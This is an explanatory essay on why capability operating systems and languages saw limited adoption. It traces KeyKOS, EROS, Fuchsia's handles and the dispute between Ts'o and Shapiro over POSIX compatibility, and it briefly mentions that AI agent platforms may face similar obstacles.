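# Why capability operating systems and languages saw limited adoption, from KeyKOS to CHERI

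## What a capability is and what counts as adoption

A capability is an unforgeable reference that designates a resource, such as a file or a network connection, and authorises its holder to use it. A program can use a file only if it holds a capability to it, no matter who started the program. Engineers have built operating systems, programming languages and processors on this idea since the 1970s, yet most computers still run each program with all the authority of the user who launched it. Four explanations come up repeatedly: capability systems could not run existing Unix programs, converting those programs cost too much, programmers found the model strange, and buyers had little reason to pay for it. Platforms that connect AI agents to files, accounts and tools may now face the same obstacles.

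### How a program gets at a file

The kernel is the core of an operating system and directly controls the memory, the disks and the network. Other programs use these by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. On Unix and its descendants, including Linux, a program usually gets access to a file by calling open() with a path, a text string such as /home/ann/letter.txt. The kernel either refuses or returns a file descriptor. The Linux manual page *open(2)* defines the descriptor as a small nonnegative integer, an index into a table that the kernel keeps for each process (running program). The program then passes that number to the kernel whenever it reads or writes the file. A program can't gain access to a file by making up a number, because the kernel uses only what its own table holds at that position.

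POSIX is the standard that specifies calls like these, along with the command shell and common utilities, so that source code written for one Unix-like system also works on another. Most existing server and command-line software relies on it. The standard is still maintained. Its current edition is *IEEE 1003.1-2024*, which ISO (2026) has since reissued as an international standard.

Each file has an access control list, a record of which users may do what to it. (Traditional Unix cuts the list down to three entries: the owner, one group, and everybody else.) Inside open(), the kernel looks up the process's user on this list and checks whether the entry allows reading or writing. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this list-oriented protection and contrasted it with ticket-oriented protection, their term for capabilities. They compared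 the two to a guard at a door who either asks the visitor's name and looks it up on a list, or only inspects the visitor's ticket.

The scheme works only if programs cannot forge capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder described one way to ensure this in hardware. Every word of memory has an extra bit, which is on only if the word contains a capability. Any ordinary write turns the bit off. A program can therefore use special instructions to copy a capability it already has, but it cannot create one from plain data.

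With a list, an administrator can see who may use a file and withdraw access by deleting a name. Saltzer and Schroeder thought capabilities weak on both counts because copies of a capability may end up anywhere, though they also credited capabilities with efficiency, simplicity and flexibility. Redell's 1974 MIT thesis had already proposed that an owner could withdraw access by handing out a capability to an intermediate object and later destroying that object. Saltzer and Schroeder described the scheme but thought it only a slight help in finding out who has access. Most real systems in 1975 used both, with capabilities underneath for speed and lists on top for people to use.

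### Ambient authority, and two ways to copy a file

A Unix program that calls open() passes a file name but no credential. The call succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program, not on whether anyone granted it access for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it.

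The standard illustration comes from Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). Suppose a user types

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, starts the copying program cp and passes it two file names as text. These strings carry no permission, so cp has to open both files itself. Since the user might have typed any two names, cp needs the user's entire authority over the file system to do its job. Careful configuration can't reduce that authority as long as cp receives names. A bug in cp, or a malicious replacement for it, therefore puts every file the user can open at risk.

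Now suppose the user types

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

Here the shell first opens the two files, using the user's authority, and then starts the program cat with two file descriptors, one for reading and one for writing. Cat copies bytes from one to the other without needing the file names, and the result on disk is the same. On today's systems cat still runs with all the user's authority, but it doesn't need it for this job. If the kernel prevented cat from opening anything by name, the copy would still work, and a malicious cat could do little more harm than writing garbage to bar.txt.

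"Little worse" is a deliberate hedge. As Watson, Anderson and colleagues noted in *Capsicum* (2010), even a read-only Unix descriptor lets its holder change a file's permission settings, which is one reason their project strengthened file descriptors into capabilities. Still, a descriptor is close to a capability, and every Unix system has always had descriptors. Miller and Shapiro concluded that capability systems differ from ordinary ones mainly by eliminating the first style of access, and only secondarily by elaborating the second. That change is modest on paper but severe for compatibility, because existing programs open files by name all the time.

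The "POSIX capabilities" described in Unix manuals are a fixed set of administrator privileges, such as the power to change the owner of any file on the machine. They are not capabilities in the sense used here, and Miller and colleagues excluded them from the family because they can't express access to one particular file.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority endangers users when a program is malicious or buggy, but it can also do damage when every program involved works as intended. The best-known case comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy called it a nearly true story, with inessential details changed, about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

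Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, which it stored in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory.

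A user who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence, and allowed it, so the debugging output overwrote the bills.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send their output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but that directory didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could reject the name BILL, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare instead added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", declaring before each request whether it was using its own authority or the user's. This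 worked until some applications needed more than two hats, and it didn't extend cleanly to authority other than file access. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from both the user and the licence, but no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

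With capabilities the staff would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file when they installed it. A user who wanted debugging output would pass in a capability to the output file. The compiler would write statistics through the first and debugging text through the second, and neither operation would involve a file name. To destroy the bills through the compiler, the user would have to hand over a capability to the billing file, and the user doesn't have one. Knowing what the file is called gets the attacker nowhere. (A user who did hold such a capability could overwrite the bills directly and would have no need of the compiler.)

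This doesn't make every deputy safe. Miller and colleagues concede that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs, and a compiler that mixed up its two capabilities would still write to the wrong place. They claim only that when a reference always includes the permission to use it, nobody can get a deputy to act on a resource by naming something they have no right to access. Access lists keep the reference and the permission separate, so each deputy has to match them correctly on every request.

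### Least privilege, attenuation and confinement

Under the principle of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder formulated it, every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire as an example of a violation. It needs a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for saved games, but on an ordinary computer it can also read all of the player's email. Access lists make such violations hard to avoid. Someone has to maintain the names on the lists, so in practice the names are those of user accounts, and all of a user's programs share one set of rights. Capability systems keep a separate set of rights for each running program.

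Least privilege also requires a way to pass on less access than one has. Attenuation does this by deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one. For example, the holder of a read-write capability to a file can make a read-only version and pass on only that, and the recipient can't turn it back into the original. The kernel may provide attenuation directly, or programmers can build it by placing a small program in front of the resource to forward some requests and drop the rest. This program can apply any rule its author can write, including one that cuts off access later.

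Confinement is a guarantee that a program cannot leak data or authority except through channels it was given. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. In Lampson's examples, the program might write the data to a file in the owner's directory, send it in a message to another process, or encode it in the bill for its services. It might also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that a second program could read the data by measuring the slowdown.

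Miller and Shapiro compared the capability solution to a pocket calculator. The buyer need not trust the manufacturer, because the buyer can see that no wires come out of the box. Similarly, the customer starts the untrusted program afresh, with only the capabilities the customer chooses. A program can obtain further capabilities only through those it already holds, so it has no path to its author unless the customer supplied one. The solution covers only overt communication, and capabilities by themselves do not stop Lampson's last trick, which he called a covert channel. Lampson thought a supervisor could block such channels by controlling the program's visible effect on the machine, though this might take a lot of resources. He offered a less demanding option, which was to limit how much data the channels can carry.

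### Where the idea came from

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in the design of a hypothetical supervisor, roughly what programmers now call a kernel. Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* (1984) notes that some earlier machines, from Burroughs and Rice among others, already had similar addressing schemes without the name. Dennis and Van Horn had in mind machines that ran many people's programs at once, where the programs needed to share some things without damaging others. They gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object and specified what the computation could do with it, and programs referred to entries by number, much as a Unix program uses file descriptors. The design already included attenuation. A program could launch a subordinate one, such as a faulty program under test, and grant it permission to execute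 a piece of code but not to read it. It could not grant permissions it lacked. MIT partially implemented the scheme on a PDP-1 computer. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed two capability systems then under construction, Cambridge's CAP and Carnegie-Mellon's Hydra, among the most advanced designs of the day. They also listed Unix from Bell Laboratories, the only one of the three whose interface became an industry standard.

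### Four levels of adoption

Whether capabilities "failed" depends largely on what counts as adoption. Every Unix machine adopted them decades ago, as file descriptors, if any capability-like mechanism counts, but hardly any system qualifies if adoption requires abolishing ambient authority. A scale with four levels is more useful, and the best way to tell the levels apart is to ask what happens to an ordinary program whose author didn't consider capabilities.

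| Level | Who uses it | What happens to the ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Research prototype | Its designers and other researchers | It usually does not run there |
| Product in a niche | Customers with a particular need | It runs only if someone adapts it or supplies a compatibility layer, software that lets programs for one system run on another |
| Optional feature of a mainstream system | Developers who switch it on for their own programs | It runs as before, with all the user's authority |
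| Default for ordinary software | Everyone on the system | It runs with only the capabilities it receives |

EROS, which Watson and colleagues cite as a typical research operating system, is at the first level. KeyKOS, the commercial system that Hardy worked on, is a candidate for the second. Capsicum fits the third because it is a part of FreeBSD that programs may use or ignore. The number of machines running a system has to be considered separately from its level, since a niche product can ship in a great many devices and a platform that makes capabilities the default for all its software can still be small.

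The step from the third level to the fourth is probably the hardest. An optional feature is easy to ship because old software keeps working unchanged, but it protects only the programs whose developers did the extra work to use it. A default applies to all programs, so someone has to deal with every program that expects to open files by name. In 2003 Miller and Shapiro found no widely deployed operating system at the fourth level. Windows, the Unix family, the Macintosh and PalmOS all routinely ran programs with far more authority than the programs needed.

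## KeyKOS and EROS: complete capability operating systems

KeyKOS was an operating system for IBM-compatible mainframes on which programs could act only through capabilities. Tymshare, the company in the confused deputy story, developed it under the name GNOSIS and began running customers' work on it in January 1983. EROS, a research system of the 1990s, brought the same design to ordinary PCs. Neither system had an equivalent of Unix's open().

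Tymshare had commercial reasons for wanting such a system. Its customers included both Ford and General Motors, who did not want to see their designs in each other's hands. Trouble had started early. Ann Hardy, who adapted the operating system for Tymshare's first machine in 1966, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ann Hardy* (2016) that customers were trying to crash it within three months. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, list three requirements behind the new design: more accurate accounting than any system then offered, service around the clock, and enough security for customers who distrusted one another. They date the start of development to 1975. (Ann Hardy is one of that paper's seven authors, though in 2016 she remembered a design team at work by 1970.)

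### Keys, nodes and domains

KeyKOS programmers called capabilities keys. According to Norm Hardy's *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985), the system keeps everything in two kinds of container, pages and nodes. A page holds 4,096 bytes of data. A node has sixteen slots that each hold one key, and a program refers to a key by its slot number. Programs can read and write the bytes in pages, but only the kernel can touch the bits of a key, so a program cannot build a key out of data. This separation serves the same purpose as the extra bit per word that Saltzer and Schroeder described, and it works on ordinary hardware.

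Pages and nodes combine into larger objects. A segment is a tree of nodes with pages at the leaves, and it serves as both a program's memory and the equivalent of a file. A domain is roughly a process. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues) describes it as three nodes. One holds the contents of the processor's registers, and another holds the sixteen keys the program can use. The third, the root node, holds the keys the kernel uses to run the domain, including one to its memory and one to its keeper. A keeper is a second domain that takes over when the first hits an error or issues an instruction it can't carry out itself.

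A new domain inherits nothing from the person who created it. It has no terminal, directory or scheduling priority unless somebody gives it a key to one. Norm Hardy's comment on debugging, "No key—no access", applies to the whole system.

Several keys can designate the same object and grant different authority over it. Attenuating authority over a single page is easy because the kernel can supply a read-only key, but trees are harder. Someone with a fetch-only key to the top node of a tree can't alter that node, but they can fetch a full-strength key from one of its slots and use it to alter the node below. KeyKOS therefore added the sense key, which weakens every key fetched through it, so its holder can read the entire tree but can't change it.

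### One message from sender to recipient

Domains do nearly all their work by sending each other messages. Suppose an accounting program uses a separate program to sort a customer list. Slot 5 of the accounting domain holds a key to the sorter, and slot 9 holds a key to the segment containing the list. The exchange then goes as follows.

1. The accounting program composes a message. It may contain a number that selects the operation, up to 4,096 bytes of data, and keys, which the program specifies by slot number. Here the program includes the key in slot 9. It then executes a CALL on slot 5.
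2. The kernel looks in slot 5 to find which domain the key designates. It doesn't check who is calling, because holding the key is sufficient.
3. If the sorter is busy, the accounting domain waits in a queue. The kernel never stores messages, so it can't run out of room for them.
4. Once the sorter is available, the kernel suspends the accounting domain, copies the data and keys to the places the sorter chose in advance, and starts the sorter. A message has room for four keys. In the last position the kernel puts a new resume key, which designates the suspended accounting domain.
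5. The sorter rearranges the list using the segment key it received, then executes a RETURN on the resume key. The accounting domain receives the reply and carries on. Every copy of that resume key becomes worthless at this moment, so nobody can reply twice, and the sorter is free for the next caller.

A program that doesn't need an answer can use FORK instead of CALL, which sends the message and lets the sender keep running.

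The call doesn't identify the caller to the sorter. The sorter gains no authority over the caller except through the keys in the message, so a bug in the sorter could scramble this list but couldn't damage the caller's other files. A service that needs to tell its clients apart can issue them different keys. Each key to a domain contains one byte, set when the key is made, and the kernel delivers that byte with every message sent using the key.

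The sorter in this example could still keep its copy of the segment key after replying. If it also held a key to its author's storage, it could copy the customer list there. KeyKOS dealt with this risk through the way it created programs and allocated resources to them.

### Meters, space banks and factories

A domain can run only while it holds a key to a meter with processor time left. Meters form a tree, and the time a domain uses counts against its own meter and all the meters above it. When any of these meters reaches zero, the domain stops without losing data, and that meter's keeper can decide whether to add more time. A company that billed by usage had reason to want this kind of metering.

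Space banks do the same for storage. A program buys pages and nodes from a bank, and the bank's owner can create smaller banks with their own limits. In an example from Bomberger and colleagues, a department that has paid for a megabyte receives a key to a bank with 256 pages. Selling a page back turns every existing key to it into a null key. A single request can also reclaim everything bought from a bank, so an owner can get rid of a program without tracking down its data.

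That answers part of Saltzer and Schroeder's complaint about withdrawing access. Their other complaint, that nobody could easily see who had access to what, still applied in 1986. Rajunas and colleagues planned a tool that would record all connections in a database, but they had only a prototype of the database.

Factories provide confinement. Rajunas and colleagues consider the owner of a secret algorithm and the owner of secret data, who want to use the two together without revealing either. The algorithm's owner installs the program in a factory, an object that makes new domains running that program, and gives out a key to the factory. Before using it, the data's owner passes this key to a factory of their own, which checks what keys the new domains would start with. Sense keys and other harmless keys are acceptable, but any key that could carry data out counts as a hole. For example,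 if the program came with a key to the algorithm owner's space bank, it could copy the data into that owner's storage, so the factory would fail the check.

If the check succeeds, the data's owner has the factory build a domain out of storage from their own bank. The owner can use the program but can't read its code, and the program has no route back to its author. The owner has to trust the factory logic, which is the same for every factory, but not the program's author. Rajunas and colleagues conceded that a program might still signal through a covert timing channel, for instance by making a shared service busy or idle, and suggested giving programs a virtual clock to prevent it.

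### Storage that survives a power cut

KeyKOS programs work only with memory and never save anything to disk themselves. The kernel moves pages and nodes between memory and disk as needed, an arrangement known as a single-level store. Every few minutes (five, in 1986) the kernel takes a checkpoint. It briefly suspends all domains, records which pages have changed, and lets the domains continue while it writes those pages to one of two reserved areas on the disk. It later copies them to their permanent locations. A power failure during this process does no harm because the previous checkpoint is still complete.

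When power returns, the machine resumes from the last complete checkpoint, which restores running programs as well as files. A program that had changed only one of two related pages at the checkpoint continues from there and changes the other. The machine may lose a few minutes of work, which is too much for a bank, so KeyKOS also let programs commit individual pages to disk immediately.

Besides its benefits for reliability, persistence lets programs keep their capabilities when the machine restarts. On Unix, file descriptors disappear at shutdown, so programs have to reopen their files by name and need some standing authority to do so. KeyKOS restores keys to the same slots of the same domains. A program that received a key to one file years ago still has it, and never needs permission to search for the file by name.

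### The production record

The January 1983 system ran on an IBM 4341 mainframe, and KeyKOS later ran on several other IBM-compatible machines, including Amdahl's. Bomberger and colleagues report that several 4341s ran for more than three years "without a logical interruption of service". The machines did lose power during that time, but their programs continued afterwards with no sign of the gap except a jump in the clock.

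At the UniForum Unix trade show in 1990, Key Logic, the company that had taken over KeyKOS, unplugged a running machine whenever visitors asked. Within thirty seconds of getting power back, the machine was working again with all its windows on the screen. Bomberger and colleagues knew of no other Unix system that could do this.

In 1986, the kernel that ran these early production systems consisted of 25,000 lines of assembler, and Rajunas and colleagues counted another 25,000 lines outside it that also had to be correct for the system to be secure. Key Logic began rewriting the kernel in C in 1988, set the project aside after ten staff-months, and had a complete version running on a workstation made by Omron, a Japanese company, by October 1990. This later kernel, with about 20,000 lines of C and fewer than 2,000 of assembler, is the one usually described. These reports all come from people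 who built or sold KeyKOS, but they are specific about machines and dates, and they show that a complete capability system could support paying customers for years.

### The business, from Tymshare to Key Logic

Tymshare never put much effort into selling its new system. Ann Hardy, then a vice president, told the Computer History Museum that by the time GNOSIS was running, management was buying other companies to raise revenue and make Tymshare attractive to a buyer. Customers weren't asking for security either. Many were moving to minicomputers in their own departments, and they assumed a machine used only by colleagues didn't need protecting.

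McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft manufacturer, acquired Tymshare in 1984. By Ann Hardy's account, its executives made clear that they did not want a woman as vice president and had no use for GNOSIS. They encouraged her to leave and take the software and its developers with her. Key Logic started in 1985 with the rights to the code but no money from McDonnell Douglas, and it renamed the system KeyKOS.

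The first funding came through Gene Amdahl, whom Ann Hardy happened to meet at a party. Amdahl's company made mainframes that competed with IBM's, and he wanted an operating system for them that didn't come from IBM. Security was therefore at most a secondary reason for funding the early work.

Ann Hardy remembered one big sale, to the computer maker Sperry, which soon became part of Unisys. She also recalled that ANZ Bank in Australia and a company in Japan licensed KeyKOS to process transactions, and that there were a few other licences. "We didn't have very many customers," she said. The technical papers confirm that KeyKOS supported commercial applications and transaction processing, but they don't name any of these buyers. The port to Omron's workstation is well documented, but it doesn't show that Omron was the Japanese customer she meant.

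Compatibility with CMS, the environment in which many IBM mainframe customers ran their programs, made those sales possible. CMS normally ran on top of an IBM control program called CP, and KeyKOS could replace CP without changes to the customer's applications. Tymshare had already used this arrangement for a credit card processor, recording each transaction in two computer centres at once.

Ann Hardy had doubts about the business from the beginning, because few people understood how much they needed security and a start-up was a bad place to buy an operating system. A company can replace an application if the supplier goes bankrupt, but everything it runs depends on the operating system. Buyers therefore had to be able to take over the code, and Key Logic sent an engineer to Sperry for about six months to teach its staff how the system worked. KeyKOS also needed hardware with paged memory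 and a privileged mode, which early minicomputers lacked, so the company couldn't follow customers who were leaving mainframes.

Money was also a problem. After outside investors came in, the board hired a new chief who, she said, spent a million dollars in six months. Then the 1990 recession made sales very hard to make. She was ready to do something else, and the company wound down. The paper by Bomberger and colleagues, which looks back on nine years of production use, fits this timing. Its contact details for enquiries are Norm Hardy's home address and an email account at Xanadu, a different software company.

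Two of her stronger claims need more caution. She said that CMS applications ran at least five times faster on KeyKOS than on CP, but the KeyKOS papers give no measurements of this. She also said that the National Computer Security Center, the US government body that evaluated secure systems, gave KeyKOS the highest rating available to a system not developed in a secure environment. The papers don't record a rating. Bomberger and colleagues mention only how "a B3 implementation" (B3 was one of the top classes on the government's scale) would divide up storage, and their wording suggests that nobody had built one yet.

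KeyKOS reached the second level of the adoption scale set out earlier. It was a working product with a few customers, mostly in transaction processing.

### EROS, CapROS and Coyotos

Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote the KeyKOS paper, started EROS (Extremely Reliable Operating System) at the University of Pennsylvania in 1991. EROS reimplemented the KeyKOS design without the original code and ran on standard PCs with Intel-compatible processors.

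EROS kept KeyKOS's pages, nodes, space banks, single-level store and checkpoints. It dropped some of the private vocabulary, so keys became capabilities again and domains became processes. It also replaced factories with constructors, and meters with a scheduler that could reserve a share of the processor for a program. Shapiro and Samuel Weber later published a proof that the confinement mechanism worked as intended in a formal model of the system. Researchers could also obtain the EROS source code, whereas Key Logic had supplied the KeyKOS source only to its licensees.

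The project's best-known result is a set of measurements that Shapiro, Jonathan Smith and David Farber presented in *EROS: A Fast Capability System* at the 1999 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles. They compared EROS with Linux on a 400 MHz Pentium II. For Linux they used lmbench, a standard collection of small tests that each measure the speed of one basic operation. EROS couldn't run those tests because it had no Unix interface, so they wrote versions that used the closest equivalent EROS operations.

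Linux was more than twice as fast at the most trivial system call, taking about 0.7 microseconds against 1.6 for EROS. Switching between processes took almost the same time on both. EROS created a new process in about a third of the time Linux took. It took about a third less time to enlarge a program's memory and to pass a small message through a pipe (a channel between two programs), and it moved bulk data through a pipe slightly faster. In a test of page faults, which occur when a program tries to use memory that the kernel hasn't yet connected to it, EROS was over a hundred times faster. This gap probably has more to do with how that version of Linux handled the test than with capabilities.

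Two projects followed EROS. Charles Landau, who had worked on KeyKOS at Tymshare and Key Logic, continued developing the EROS code under the name CapROS. Shapiro began a new design, Coyotos, and a programming language, BitC, meant to make it practical to prove the kernel correct. He joined Microsoft in 2009, and work on Coyotos stopped. Neither system gained many users, so the EROS line remains a series of research prototypes.

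### The performance explanation

A common explanation for the limited adoption of capability systems is that they were too slow. That reputation comes partly from early capability processors, some of which were slow. KeyKOS and EROS implemented capabilities in software on ordinary processors, so they are a better test of whether that approach is also slow.

Sending a message is the operation that matters most, because a capability system replaces many direct calls with messages between separate programs. In 1986, Rajunas and colleagues reported that it took about 200 instructions on IBM's System/370. Bomberger and colleagues later reported 90 instructions on the same family of machines, and up to 500 clock cycles on the Motorola processor in the Omron workstation. Neither paper explains the drop from 200 to 90. The developers may have improved the code or counted a narrower part of it. Both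 instruction counts are small for an operation that changes the running program, its memory and its access rights at once.

Bomberger and colleagues also timed a prototype of Unix on top of KeyKOS against Mach 2.5, the Unix system that Omron supplied for the same workstation. The results went in both directions:

| Operation | Speed of Unix on KeyKOS relative to Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Opening and closing a file | 0.26 times |
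| Simplest system call | 0.4 times |
| Sending data through a pipe and back | 0.56 times |
| Creating a process and ending it | 6.4 times |
| Writing and reading a one-megabyte file | 6.5 times |
| Growing and shrinking a program's memory | 14 times |

Together with the EROS results, this is enough to reject the strong version of the claim, that capabilities make all of an operating system's basic operations slow. Checking a capability takes little time because the kernel only has to look in a slot. The simplest system call was slower in both comparisons, but programs spend little of their time on calls that do almost nothing.

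It's much less clear how fast a whole capability system would be under ordinary use. Microbenchmarks repeat one operation many times, usually with everything it needs already in the processor's fastest memory, while a real application mixes thousands of different operations. They also measure the time per message, but the number of messages depends on how finely the designers divide the system. In the file-opening test, for example, the developers had put every file and directory in its own domain, which added four domain switches to the innermost loop of looking up a name. Each switch took little time, but opening a file still took nearly four times as long as on Mach. Their preferred fix was to put the directory structure of a whole file system into a single domain. That would have been faster, but a fault in that domain could then affect every file in the file system.

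The disk result has a different weakness. When a program wrote to a file, KeyKOS didn't write to the disk until the next checkpoint, so the two systems were not doing the same work at the same time. Bomberger and colleagues repeated the test with a checkpoint running alongside, and KeyKOS was still 5.9 times as fast. But they called the whole comparison limited and said that anyone choosing a system for production would need a more careful one. As with EROS, the people who measured the system had also designed it.

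The measurements are also weak evidence of what buyers believed. The EROS results appeared years after Key Logic had closed, too late to influence its customers. Some Unix developers' reactions to the prototype ranged from "shocked to appalled" at how many processes it used, and they found it hard to accept that switching between processes could take less time than the code it replaced. Such doubts can put developers off whether or not they are justified. But when Ann Hardy listed what had made KeyKOS hard to sell, she mentioned speed only as a point in its favour.

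## Compatibility with Unix programs, and how Google's Fuchsia handled it

KeyKOS won some of its customers because it could run their existing CMS programs. For later systems, most existing programs came from Unix and expected POSIX. Much of POSIX suits a capability system, because calls such as read() and write() take file descriptors. The problems come from calls that let a program name a resource it has not been given.

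### What POSIX takes for granted

On a typical Unix machine, all programs share one tree of files. The path /home/ann/letter.txt leads to the same file whichever program uses it, so any program can ask for any file. The kernel also gives each process a number when it starts, and any other program can use that number to refer to it. Since every program can name almost everything, the kernel uses each process's user identity to decide which requests to allow.

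The kill() call relies on both process numbers and user identities. It takes the number of a process and the number of a signal, a short notification that can interrupt or end the process. Suppose Ann is running a text editor as process 4127 and a Solitaire game. The game calls kill(4127, 9), where 9 is the signal that ends a process at once. The kernel finds process 4127 in its table, checks that both programs belong to Ann, and ends the editor, even though Ann never gave the game access to it. If the game doesn't have the editor's number, it can try every number.

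Fuchsia, an operating system that Google wrote from scratch, has a capability-based kernel called Zircon. Its nearest equivalent to this use of kill() is zx_task_kill(), which takes a handle, Zircon's name for a capability. To the program, a handle is also an integer, but the kernel looks it up in a table private to the calling process. The reference page, Fuchsia's *task kill*, lists separate errors for a number that isn't a valid handle, a handle to the wrong kind of object, and a handle without the right to destroy its object. If the game tries every possible number, it can only find handles it already holds. It can't end the editor unless somebody gave it a suitable handle to the editor, even though both programs belong to Ann.

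A library could translate one call into the other only if it had a handle to every process the program might name, and giving the program all those handles would restore its ambient authority.

### The argument between Ts'o and Shapiro

In June 1999, a discussion of EROS on the Linux kernel mailing list turned to compatibility. Theodore Ts'o, a Linux developer at MIT, argued in *Re: Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture* (1999) that capabilities would rule out POSIX compatibility, because calls such as open(), unlink(), rename(), bind() and accept() would need a capability as an extra argument. He thought this would improve security, since programs would have to specify which privilege they were using and nobody could run something with administrator powers by accident. It would also mean more work for programmers, especially those who wrote network services, but he thought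 the extra work was worthwhile.

Ts'o was more worried about losing the existing software. A pure capability system would have to do without the GNU utilities and the X Window System, which handled graphics on Unix. Linux had taken off so quickly partly because its developers could reuse such programs. Ts'o expected people to propose a compatibility layer, but objected that programs inside it would get none of the benefits of capabilities. Somebody would still have to persuade application programmers to rewrite their software. He didn't call this impossible, but he thought the "energy barrier" was high.

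Jonathan Shapiro, the designer of EROS, replied the next day that the calls on Ts'o's list weren't the problem, since most of them take file descriptors, which are capabilities. He was only partly right. Although bind() and accept() take a descriptor, open(), unlink() and rename() take path names, and even bind() also takes an address that may come from a namespace shared with other programs. Shapiro then put the choice more starkly than Ts'o had, saying that a system could facilitate secure collaboration or run POSIX applications, but "you cannot do both."

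In the same message, however, he said that a "compatibility box" works surprisingly well and that most of a user's daily environment could stay in POSIX, especially if the box ran about as fast as a real POSIX system. The two statements are consistent if the choice applies to each program rather than to the whole machine. Ordinary utilities would stay in the box, and programs that needed to cooperate without trusting each other would use capabilities directly.

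On this reading, Ts'o and Shapiro agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about whether enough people would want a system on which most programs ran in the box. If a user's email, browser and documents are all inside, the capability system underneath protects little that the user cares about. Ts'o overstated one point, though, because the box can itself be a confined program with capabilities to only some of the machine's files and devices. This protects the rest of the machine from every program in the box, although those programs still have only Unix's protection from one another.

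### A Unix box on KeyKOS

Shapiro had some evidence for his optimism. The second half of the KeyKOS paper, which he co-wrote, describes KeyNIX, the Unix prototype whose speed was covered in the previous section. Bomberger and colleagues report that one developer built it in six months, starting in July 1990, without looking at the Unix source code. It had about 16,000 lines of C and drew on an earlier port of Minix, a small Unix-like system.

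The prototype was designed for binary compatibility, the ability to run existing program files without recompiling them. Each Unix process ran as a KeyKOS domain, with a second domain as its keeper. When the program made a Unix system call, KeyKOS treated the instruction as an error and sent the keeper a message containing the program's registers and a key to the program's domain. The keeper identified the call, carried it out using KeyKOS services, and let the program continue. Each process had its own copy of the Unix keeper, so a program that crashed its copy didn't affect the others.

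The keepers still had to share one segment containing the process table and the open-file table, and each held a key to the root of the Unix file system. So the prototype rebuilt Unix's global process numbers and global file tree on top of KeyKOS, which had neither. KeyKOS confined the Unix environment as a whole, but only the keepers' own checks could protect Unix programs from each other.

Compatibility was good for such a small effort. The X Window System, compilers, shells and file utilities ran from files copied from the existing Omron machine. Bomberger and colleagues put compatibility with Omron's version of BSD Unix at 99%, but don't explain how they got that figure. The developer implemented the system calls that X, the shell and similar tools needed and left out others. One call always returned the same made-up usage figures, because the shell used the call but didn't depend on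 the result. Some programs built for Mach 2.5 needed relinking, and the prototype had no networking.

Signals were the hardest part. A Unix signal can arrive at any moment, even while a program is waiting for something else, but a KeyKOS domain handles one message at a time. A keeper waiting for a slow terminal would have missed the signal. The developer put small queueing domains between the keepers and any device that might be slow, which meant an extra domain at each end of every pipe. These extra domains were the main reason pipes ran at about half the speed of Mach's. The authors later realised that the queues were unnecessary, since Unix doesn't guarantee exactly when a signal will interrupt a call.

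On the other hand, KeyNIX was 11.6 times as fast as Mach at exec(), which replaces the program a process is running and which a shell uses for most commands. According to Bomberger and colleagues, someone editing text and running shell scripts under X wouldn't notice a significant difference overall. They developed the system themselves, but their impression fits the mixed measurements and supports Shapiro's claim about speed.

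Closer compatibility could also weaken the design. The authors thought a commercial version would probably have to support vnodes, a standard interface that lets Unix systems plug in existing file systems, and they expected this to greatly reduce reliability. They preferred a new file system without the bugs of the old ones.

KeyNIX is strong evidence that capability systems could run Unix programs. It was an unfinished prototype, so we can't judge from it how customers would have received a complete Unix on KeyKOS. Its design supports Ts'o's objection, because the programs that ran unchanged still shared one file tree and one process table.

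### Handles, channels and components in Fuchsia

Google had far more money and staff than Key Logic, and it controlled the hardware and software of some of its products. This makes Fuchsia a useful test of how far a large company could take a capability system.

Fuchsia's *Zircon Kernel Concepts* describes how programs reach kernel objects such as processes, areas of memory and communication channels. Nearly all system calls require a handle, which the kernel checks as it does for zx_task_kill(). The objects have no access lists, because each handle carries its own rights. Two handles to the same object can carry different rights, even within one process. A program can duplicate a handle with fewer rights and pass on the weaker copy, so the kernel itself supports attenuation.

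A few calls, such as those that read the clock or sleep, need no handle. When a call creates a new object, the kernel applies limits set on the job, a group of processes that Zircon manages together. A program without a handle to a job can't start another process.

Programs communicate through channels, each with two ends. A message can contain data and handles, as in KeyKOS, but sending a handle removes it from the sender's table, so a sender that wants to keep its access has to duplicate the handle first.

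A new process starts with only the handles its creator supplies. Fuchsia's *Software isolation model* explains that some of these handles refer to directories, which the process arranges into a private tree called its namespace. One program's namespace might contain its own package under /pkg and system services under /svc, while another program on the same machine has different contents at the same paths. When a program opens /data/letter.txt, the request goes to whatever directory its creator supplied as /data. If the creator didn't supply one, the open fails. A process can't add entries to its own namespace, because that would let it grant itself access.

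Fuchsia therefore lets programs keep using path names without a global file tree, by making each path local to one program. This removes much of the conflict that Ts'o saw in open(). It doesn't help with kill(), because a process number has to identify the same process in different programs.

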